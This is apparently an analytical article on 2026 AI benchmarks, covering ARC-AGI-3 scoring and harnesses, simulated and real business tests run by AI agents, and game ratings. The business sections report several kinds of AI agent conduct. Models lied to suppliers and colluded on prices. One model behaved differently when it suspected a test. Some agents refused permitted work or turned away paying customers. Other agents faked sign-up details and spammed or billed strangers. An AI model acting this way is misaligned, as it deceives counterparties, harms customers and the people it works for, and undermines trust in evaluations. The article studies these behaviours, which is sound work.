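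Members of the public played the games in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at each game they played, and had never seen it before. About ten people tried each game, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI later used the official logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the scale used for models.

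momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for models "basically p-hacking". The accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize explains how it arrives at both figures, but they do measure different things. On a common scale, the gap in March was closer to 48% against 0.5%, and even that comparison sets public games against hidden ones. The gap was still enormous.

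At launch, the baseline was the second-best of about ten players. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation switched to the median player on 14 April and also raised the maximum level score from 1.00 to 1.15. One reason was that, in at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blindly could rule out the shortest solution, so a single lucky player could set an unfair standard. The other was that one slow level could reduce an excellent player's score to below 100%. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

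The median covers only players who completed the level. If there is an even number of them, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players. The baseline is therefore the pace of a typical successful player.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface, without tools, and carries forward only the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize introduced in September, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

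| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard, original prompt |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard, original prompt |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard, revised prompt |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
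| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The harness for GPT-6.2 comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The prompt changed in June because GPT and Gemini models had responded to the original differently from other models. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the new prompt invited models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models, so the scores from March and May are not strictly comparable with later ones.

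Many models still score poorly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 15 ARC-AGI-3 scores for models released from September to November. Six are above 96%, six are below 6%, and three are in between. The models below 6% include Claude Haiku 5.5 (2.82%), Inkling 2 Small (2.55%), Meta's Muse Spark Open (0.42%) and two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (3.26% and 5.81%).

Success on the older puzzles doesn't predict which group a model will be in. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%, but Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of this difference may come from the harness, because the list gives one score per model without identifying the harness used. The harness may also partly explain the low scores of other small models.

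Specialised systems have also improved. Faisal reports that the winning team in the 2026 competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the fully private games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that entries had to run offline on a single graphics processor and finish all the games within nine hours. Teams design such systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so the result is better evidence of what a small, targeted system can achieve than of general ability.

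### Wrong theories in 160 replays

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote down the right strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Models most often identified what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then pour paint to copy the target picture.

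The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated the symbol-matching game ls20 as Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks.

Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from that theory.

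The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to stick to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it noticed the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because its scored runs did not return reasoning, so the foundation had to study it in a separate test mode.

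By July the diagnosis had shifted to planning. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes the foundation's analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, the first leading model it had verified to complete a whole game. Sol almost always worked out the main mechanics but failed later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a longer plan. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception rather than planning determines results on ARC-AGI-3.

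The launch paper had ruled out perception as the cause, based on an experiment with Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. But that harness also let the model run code to extract information from earlier screens, which could have helped it perceive them, so the experiment doesn't separate perception from the other abilities. Both diagnoses also wrongly assumed that the model could build on its earlier reasoning.

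### What the models could remember

OpenAI found Sol's low score hard to reconcile with its success on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record held at most about 42 screens, too few for a hard level that takes 50 moves.

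OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. It completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI does not report separate scores for the two settings, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the hidden ones, so these results do not put Sol ahead, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* suggested they did.

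ARC Prize had a good reason to be wary of harnesses. A harness can contain its designers' insight into particular games, and the score then measures their intelligence as well as the model's. The Duke harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game left it at 0% on another. In a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, Chollet rejected harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are open to all of a provider's customers, as long as ARC Prize states the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between providers less even.

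In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, with six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs (the costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
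| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences within a column mean little. Chance variation may also explain why the Standard harness score was higher with no effort than with low effort.

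The comparison could mean that the Standard harness understates Astra's ability. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and its products keep it too. The human testers also remembered the reasons for their earlier moves. Neither harness gives the model any information about the games, so Astra had to learn whatever it knew about them in the adapter runs by playing.

The 99.9% can also be read as the score of a model and a memory system together. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every provider the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Standard harness partly tests how well a model decides what to write down, and Astra did not do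 this well enough to get near 100%.

Both readings are correct. The 99.9% score better indicates what a customer's system can learn when it keeps its reasoning, while the 62.7% score is fairer to compare with other models' Standard scores. The widely shared comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is unfair, as The Next Web also argues. With the same kind of harness, the scores are 7.8% and 62.7%. That is still a large gain in two months, and a change in memory settings can't explain it.

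On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, counting the public and semi-private sets together, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. A model that has to rediscover the game at every move repeats the same reasoning each time. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

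### How Astra played

Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, as other models had, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and denser. In a game with a rotating hub and rods of different colours, it recorded the level, the hub's position and the length of each rod in one line. It wrote plans in the same shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. Another line listed the screen positions of the controls. Notes like these contain general rules about the game, which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had often failed to form or keep.

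In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize doesn't compare these runs with the human results, because the human testers had no such tools.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, had least expected this result. In August 2025, it reported "a clear divide" between people and AI in action efficiency. The best agent in its preview competition had completed just 18 levels in 255,964 actions, mostly by trial and error. The foundation expected even a model that could finish the games to need far more exploration than a person. Instead,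 leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play it about as efficiently as people do.

### What the early scores had shown

The scores below 1% showed that models could not learn these games when they lost their reasoning after every move. Many people took the scores as evidence that models lacked the general ability to adapt to new situations. OpenAI's experiment suggests they were partly right. Better memory nearly tripled Sol's score to 38.3%, but this was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester on the same games. The models of early 2026 may have had a similar weakness, though no one has published scores for them with their reasoning preserved.

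Forecasts from July were only partly right. Alberto noted that extending the trend would bring a perfect score by the end of the year, and with the adapter it came within two months. Alberto also thought that reaching 50% now depended on the scaffolding around the model rather than greater intelligence, but Astra passed 50% with the old scaffolding.

Anthropic did not say why Opus 5 did so much better than earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible explanation. The launch paper had described how developers could do this by generating many similar tasks and training a model on its successful attempts. The hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones, so training on similar games should help less than it did with the older puzzles, but outsiders can't measure how much it helped.

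ARC Prize watches for such effects by comparing public and semi-private scores. The comparison is hard to interpret because the foundation's launch paper says the public games are easier, while its testing policy says the semi-private ones are. Early results fit the paper, with Opus 4.8 scoring 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize calls Astra's performance "a major milestone" but does not consider it proof of AGI, and said at the launch that even a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the model's symbolic notes, having long argued that AI needs such representations. He considers the robustness of this ability the key question and expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

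## Running a business in Vending-Bench 2 and MMM-Bench

Someone running a business can't rely on fixed rules as a player of ARC-AGI-3 can, because customers change their minds, suppliers cheat and a rainy week can spoil a good plan. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has built two benchmarks around this uncertainty. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of running a vending machine, while MMM-Bench, whose results came out in December 2026, uses real money and real customers.

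### A simulated year

According to Andon Labs' page *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts the benchmark with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks for wholesalers on the web, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but it ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces, puts Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the other agent benchmarks it lists at 175 or fewer.

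Some suppliers try to exploit the model, for example by quoting absurd prices or switching the goods after agreeing a deal. Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand a refund at any time.

Only the money in the bank at the end of the year counts toward the score. The model is told this in its instructions, so it should sell off its stock in the last weeks. This rule makes it fairly clear which model did best, but it reduces thousands of decisions to one number. *AutoVend* (2026) explains that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so this related benchmark adds separate measures of how they operate.

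Simulated customers follow a formula. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, the paper on the first version, describe how the simulation gives each product a base level of daily sales $q_0$, a reference price $p_0$ and a price elasticity $\varepsilon$, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. In its simplest form, the number sold at price $p$ is

$$q = m\,q_0\left(1 + \varepsilon\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right)$$

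where $m$ combines the effects of the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine. The simulation then adds random noise.

Suppose a drink costs the model $1 per can and sells 10 cans a day at a reference price of $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. The best price is then about $2.17, which brings in a profit of $10.21 a day. If the model pays its supplier 40% more, the best price rises to about $2.37 and the daily profit falls to $7.01, so even a model that always sets the best price loses almost a third of its profit by overpaying its supplier.

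### Runs that fell apart in the first version

The 2025 version was shorter, with at most 2,000 messages per run, and the score included the value of unsold stock. The model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it had a notepad and two databases. Each model had five runs, at least one of which went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with.

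The trouble usually began when a model tried to stock the machine on the morning of a supplier's confirmed delivery date, assuming the goods had already arrived. They often came later in the day, so the attempt failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many models took the error as a sign of something worse. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini looked for someone to resolve the problem, and later spent about 1,300 messages describing the tools it meant to use without using them.

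In each of these situations, the models misread what was happening and based later decisions on the mistake. None of the situations required a clever plan. Such misreadings are one of the competing explanations for a low score on any long task.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the models failed because their memory had filled up. They compared the day each model's memory became full with the day it stopped making sales. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, so they concluded that the growing length of the input could not fully explain the failures.

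That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, on average, although its memory did not fill until day 111. Without that model, the correlation for the other eight is 0.81. The order of events is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. So a full memory does not explain the failures, although poor use of memory may have contributed. Sonnet, for example, wrote long daily summaries in its notepad and never looked at them again.

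The human baseline in this version was one person who played for five hours and finished with $844 after 67 simulated days. That was well below Sonnet's average but above every model's worst run. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. This is plausible, but a single run can't show how much human results vary.

### Scores and their spread

Vending-Bench 2 scores are averages over five or six runs. The table combines scores from Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from the same month. It also includes two mid-November scores, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, from a news report discussed below.

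| Model | Average final balance | Spread on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |

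The leaderboard doesn't label the spreads. If they are standard deviations across five runs, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four times its standard error, which is convincing. If they are standard errors, the lead is less than twice its standard error and could more plausibly be due to chance.

On either reading, many of the smaller gaps are not meaningful. Opus 5 is only $245 ahead of the older Opus 4.7, and Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of about $970 over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than Astra's own spread. The newer Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5. If its runs varied as much as those of Opus 5, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors even on the more favourable reading, and could easily be luck.

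Andon Labs noticed that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. This steady tool use is a clear change from 2025, when every model eventually slowed down and stopped selling.

Rankings can also look different after accounting for the cost of running the model. At list prices, a simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs from the final balances would reduce Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

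In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the benchmark, several models run machines at the same location. They can undercut each other's prices and, unlike opponents in poker or chess, agree to trade. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, averaging $10,530 to Opus 5.5's $8,094 and Grok 4.7's $7,930. Opus 5.5 finished ahead of Grok 4.7, the reverse of their solo results, but the gap was under $200 and four games are too few to draw a conclusion from it.

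### Where the $63,000 comes from

A dollar score has no natural maximum, so it is hard to know whether $16,000 is good. For comparison, Andon Labs estimated what a good strategy could earn. It took the most profitable product models had found in early runs and assumed that a good player could get suppliers to halve their price and could use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine. This gave a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000.

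Gemini 4 Carbon's score is about a quarter of that estimate. This doesn't necessarily mean that models are a quarter as good as people at this job, although Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, comes close to saying so. It describes the estimate as what "a strong human strategy" could reach and concludes that top models achieve only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance".

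But the $63,000 figure is calculated by multiplying several assumptions, and no skilled human has earned that much in the simulation. If suppliers won't go as low as half price, or the product sells less well once the machine is full of it, the player would earn less on each of the 302 days. A real player would also make mistakes, lose money to cheats and pay refunds. However, a player could earn more than the estimate by finding a more profitable product. The estimate is useful as evidence that the simulation leaves room for much higher scores. A human baseline would require several people to play the full year, which would take each of them about 27 hours at the pace of the person who played the first version.

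### What a bank balance rewards

A model can increase its balance by lying to suppliers, refusing refunds or, in the Arena, fixing prices with rivals. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always decided against it.

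A dollar saved by lying raises the score as much as a dollar saved by finding a better wholesaler, so some of the difference between two models' scores may come from their scruples rather than their planning. Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, though. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it led the leaderboard in September, ahead of several models that did.

### A model that recognised the test

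In November 2026 Andon Labs found a different problem with Claude Fable 5.2. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognized the test and recalled the paper about it. The model recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which matches Backlund and Petersson's formula.

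Fable 5.2 suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, that customers' complaints were exam questions and that its trading partners weren't real. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. It finished the year in twelfth place with $9,628.

The reported twelfth place is consistent with the other published scores if some newer models also scored higher. In September, only three models on the leaderboard had more than $9,628. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Carbon bring the number to six, so five more must have been added between late September and mid-November. This is plausible because Google alone released several models in that period, but the exact rank depends on 新智元's report being accurate. The rank is also weak evidence of ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol was only $9 behind.

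The model's suspicions may not fully explain its poor result. Andon Labs considers reluctance to take risks only part of the reason, and 新智元 also mentions a weak memory. In the drink example, paying 40% more for stock was enough to cut profit by almost a third. Fable 5.2 also earned 78% more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, so its suspicions did not stop it from improving.

The effect could raise or lower the score. Remembering the demand formula is a form of contamination, and it should help a model set prices. A model that doubts its customers exist might refuse refunds more easily, which would also raise its balance. Expecting a trap behind every order makes a model cautious, and some caution is justified because suppliers in this simulation do cheat. A small order limits the damage if the supplier is fraudulent, but the model loses its discount on every order that goes well.

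A score measures business planning only if the model behaves in the simulation roughly as it would in a real business. If the model is also guessing what the examiners have planned, its balance partly reflects those guesses. A model that plans well could then score low because it misunderstands the test, and another could score high because it remembers how the test works. Correcting for this requires knowing how large the effect is.

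Researchers have begun to use other tests to measure whether models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it measures cheating rather than profit. Still, it is good evidence that Fable 5.2 can act differently when it believes it is being tested.

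cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about the developer's own safety tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found that awareness of a test influenced a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour would have differed without that awareness, so a reader can't tell whether the results look better or worse than they should.

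A version of peralice's experiment would work for Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs could run the same simulated year with and without a sentence about testing, then repeat it with a different type of business and a demand formula that no paper describes. If Fable 5.2's balance rose in the unfamiliar business while other models' balances stayed the same, suspicion of being tested would be a likely cause of its earlier weak results. If it still placed small orders and overpaid, poor trading would probably be the cause.

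### Fifteen real businesses

MMM-Bench (Make Me a Million-Bench) uses real businesses instead of simulated ones. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and had to come up with the ideas themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. Trading began on 30 November and lasted 77 hours.

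All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each business's sales and losses, from which the averages can be calculated. Adding the revenue Faisal reports to the losses gives roughly how much each model spent.

| Model | Losses of its five businesses | Average loss | Sales | Revenue | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 | $447 |
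| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 | $1,410 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, though Andon Labs thought this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The conclusion turned out to be right for these models over three days, since an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all 15 businesses.

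Fable 5.2 was the only model that found customers regularly. It sold same-day funeral programmes for $338 in total and energy-code reports for builders for $316. It also spent more than either of the others, even though it placed small orders in Vending-Bench 2. This difference is only a hint that suspicion held it back in the simulation, because buying advertisements and ordering soft drinks are very different decisions.

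The ranking of the three models is uncertain. Almost half of Fable's total loss came from the funeral business, and its average loss exceeds Astra's by only about 1.3 standard errors. The difference between Fable and Neon is even less reliable. Astra clearly lost less than Neon, by about three standard errors, but mostly because it spent so little.

The 77-hour test also puts businesses that invest at a disadvantage. A new shop that spends $300 to find out which advertisements work may earn the money back over the following months, but MMM-Bench records only the $300. Vending-Bench 2 gives a model a year to recover such costs. Running the test at the start of December may also have distorted demand, since several of the businesses, such as Santa Picked Up, sold Christmas products.

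The trading rules narrowed the choice of business further. Agents could not contact strangers with offers, had to deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Such rules are sensible given the results of a similar test, which Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described in September. Seven models each had $300, 72 hours and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431 in invoices that Bottleneck Labs cancelled. Most of the total was for work that one of the models had never done.

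With cold emails ruled out, advertising was the obvious way to reach customers, and all 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that rate, Fable's 11 sales took roughly 650 clicks. If 4% of those clicks had led to a purchase, Fable would have made about 26 sales and, at its average price, about $940 in extra revenue. Its businesses would still have lost about $70 in total, before any cost of making the additional products. To make a profit, Fable also needed cheaper clicks, higher prices or repeat customers, and 77 hours left little time to win repeat customers.

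Some of the obstacles had little to do with business sense. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and took the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Fable would not enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, but Neon did so twice. Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have. The profit figure reflects what the models lost by being careful, but it does not account for the risk Neon took.

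The published losses also leave out the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' test, the agents used about $2,800 worth of AI and spent $360 on transactions. If the ratio in MMM-Bench was similar, the models were by far the largest expense.

Andon Labs concludes that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The first claim is accurate for these three models over these 77 hours. The claim that they are getting close is harder to support, because even a capable person might lose money in the first three days of a new business. To test this, Andon Labs would have to give some people $1,000 each and have them follow the same rules.

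## Playing poker, Werewolf and chess against opponents

In chess and two-player poker, one player can gain only if the other loses, unlike in the simulated businesses of Vending-Bench Arena. A plan that ignores the opponent's replies will usually fail. Chess players can see the whole position, so the difficulty is working out what each side can do next. Poker adds hidden cards and chance, so a good decision can still lose money. In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, players have secret roles and argue about whom to vote out, so a player has to persuade others and notice when they lie.

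Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, runs all three games in Game Arena, which it launched with Google DeepMind in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, according to Chessdom. Poker and Werewolf followed in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

### How a match works

In the chess games of *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the position and all earlier moves as text and must answer with a legal move, without being given a list of legal moves. If the move is illegal, the harness reports only that it was illegal, and the model loses the game after a fourth failed attempt. Each pair of models plays 40 games, with each model playing White in 20.

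The poker game is two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players bet on two private cards each and up to five shared ones. Matches last 100 hands. Both players' private cards become visible after every hand, and the model can read the full record to look for habits to exploit. To reduce the effect of luck, the two models then play the same 100 deals again with their seats and cards swapped.

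Werewolf has eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim every night. The other six include a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. The survivors debate each day and vote to exile someone. The villagers win if they exile both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

In trial games of Werewolf with Gemini 3 Pro in every seat, the villagers won 73% of the time under the usual rules, which let the Seer reveal its role at once and rely on the Doctor's protection every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore changed several rules, for example by forbidding the Doctor to protect the same player two nights in a row, and the villagers' win rate fell to 57%.

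### Ratings and the pool of opponents

For chess, Game Arena turns results into Elo ratings. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead therefore predicts about ten wins for every loss. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once, counting a draw as half a win. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. On the chess list, the weakest model is rated zero.

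In the first full tournament, with models from early 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 came last and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 189 points. By November DeepSeek was no longer in the pool and Sonnet 4.5 was last, with 0. GPT-5.2 lost 102 points over the same period and GPT-5 mini gained 17, whereas every model would have lost 189 if only the zero point had moved. Chance explains some of this, since the early ratings had margins of error of up to about 100 points, and Kaggle also updated the harness for some models. Changes in the pool also affect the ratings, because the formula assumes that each model has a single level of strength against all opponents. If a model does unusually well against one type of opponent, its rating will change when such opponents join or leave.

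*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest standings, covering 39 models and ten games. Kaggle now stops arranging matches between two models once their order is clear, which has cut the number of games played by about 62%. The table shows a selection of the models. Each column has its own zero, and the ten-game rating weights every game equally.

| Model | Chess (November 2026) | Poker (October 2026) | Ten games |
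|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | – | 424 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 | 353 | 266 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 439 | 313 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,343 | 0 | 201 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,315 | – | 356 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,245 | 412 | 284 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,134 | 417 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 375 | 248 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads in chess by enough to score about 75% against the runner-up. Google's models also did best at Werewolf. Google owns the platform where they played, but the game records are public, so outsiders can check them.

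Success in one game is a poor guide to success in another. Claude Opus 5 ranks 26th in chess and sixth in poker, while Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks sixth in chess and last of 28 in poker. Even Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, ranks last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a children's pencil-and-paper game. It wrote more than twice as many tokens per turn in that game as any other model, so it may have lost some games by hitting an output or time limit.

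### How many hands it takes to separate two models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues scored the early 2026 poker tournament in big blinds won per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). GPT-5.2 came first with 47, and the 95% interval ran from 40 to 54 after 180,000 hands. A margin of 7 means a standard error of about 3.6. Since 180,000 hands make 1,800 blocks of 100, the standard deviation of a single block is about

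$$\sigma = 3.6 \times \sqrt{1800} \approx 152$$

In a typical block, then, luck moved GPT-5.2's result by about three times its average winnings.

Suppose two models play the same opponents and their true win rates differ by $d$ big blinds per 100 hands. For a difference of that size to reach the usual 95% threshold, each model must play

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

blocks. Even then, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 raises the chance of detecting the gap to 80%.

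| True gap per 100 hands | Hands per model, 50% chance | Hands per model, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 big blinds | 44,000 | 91,000 |
| 10 big blinds | 180,000 | 360,000 |
| 5 big blinds | 710,000 | 1.4 million |

These figures depend on how a model plays. The margin was 4 for the cautious Gemini 3 Pro and 12 for the very aggressive Grok 4, so the number of hands could be a third or three times as large.

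GPT-5.2's lead of 17 over o3 is convincing by this standard, but Claude Opus 4.5's lead of 5 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't. An earlier contest, PokerBattle, had only about 3,800 hands per model. With the same variance, that gives a margin of about 48, as large as GPT-5.2's win rate.

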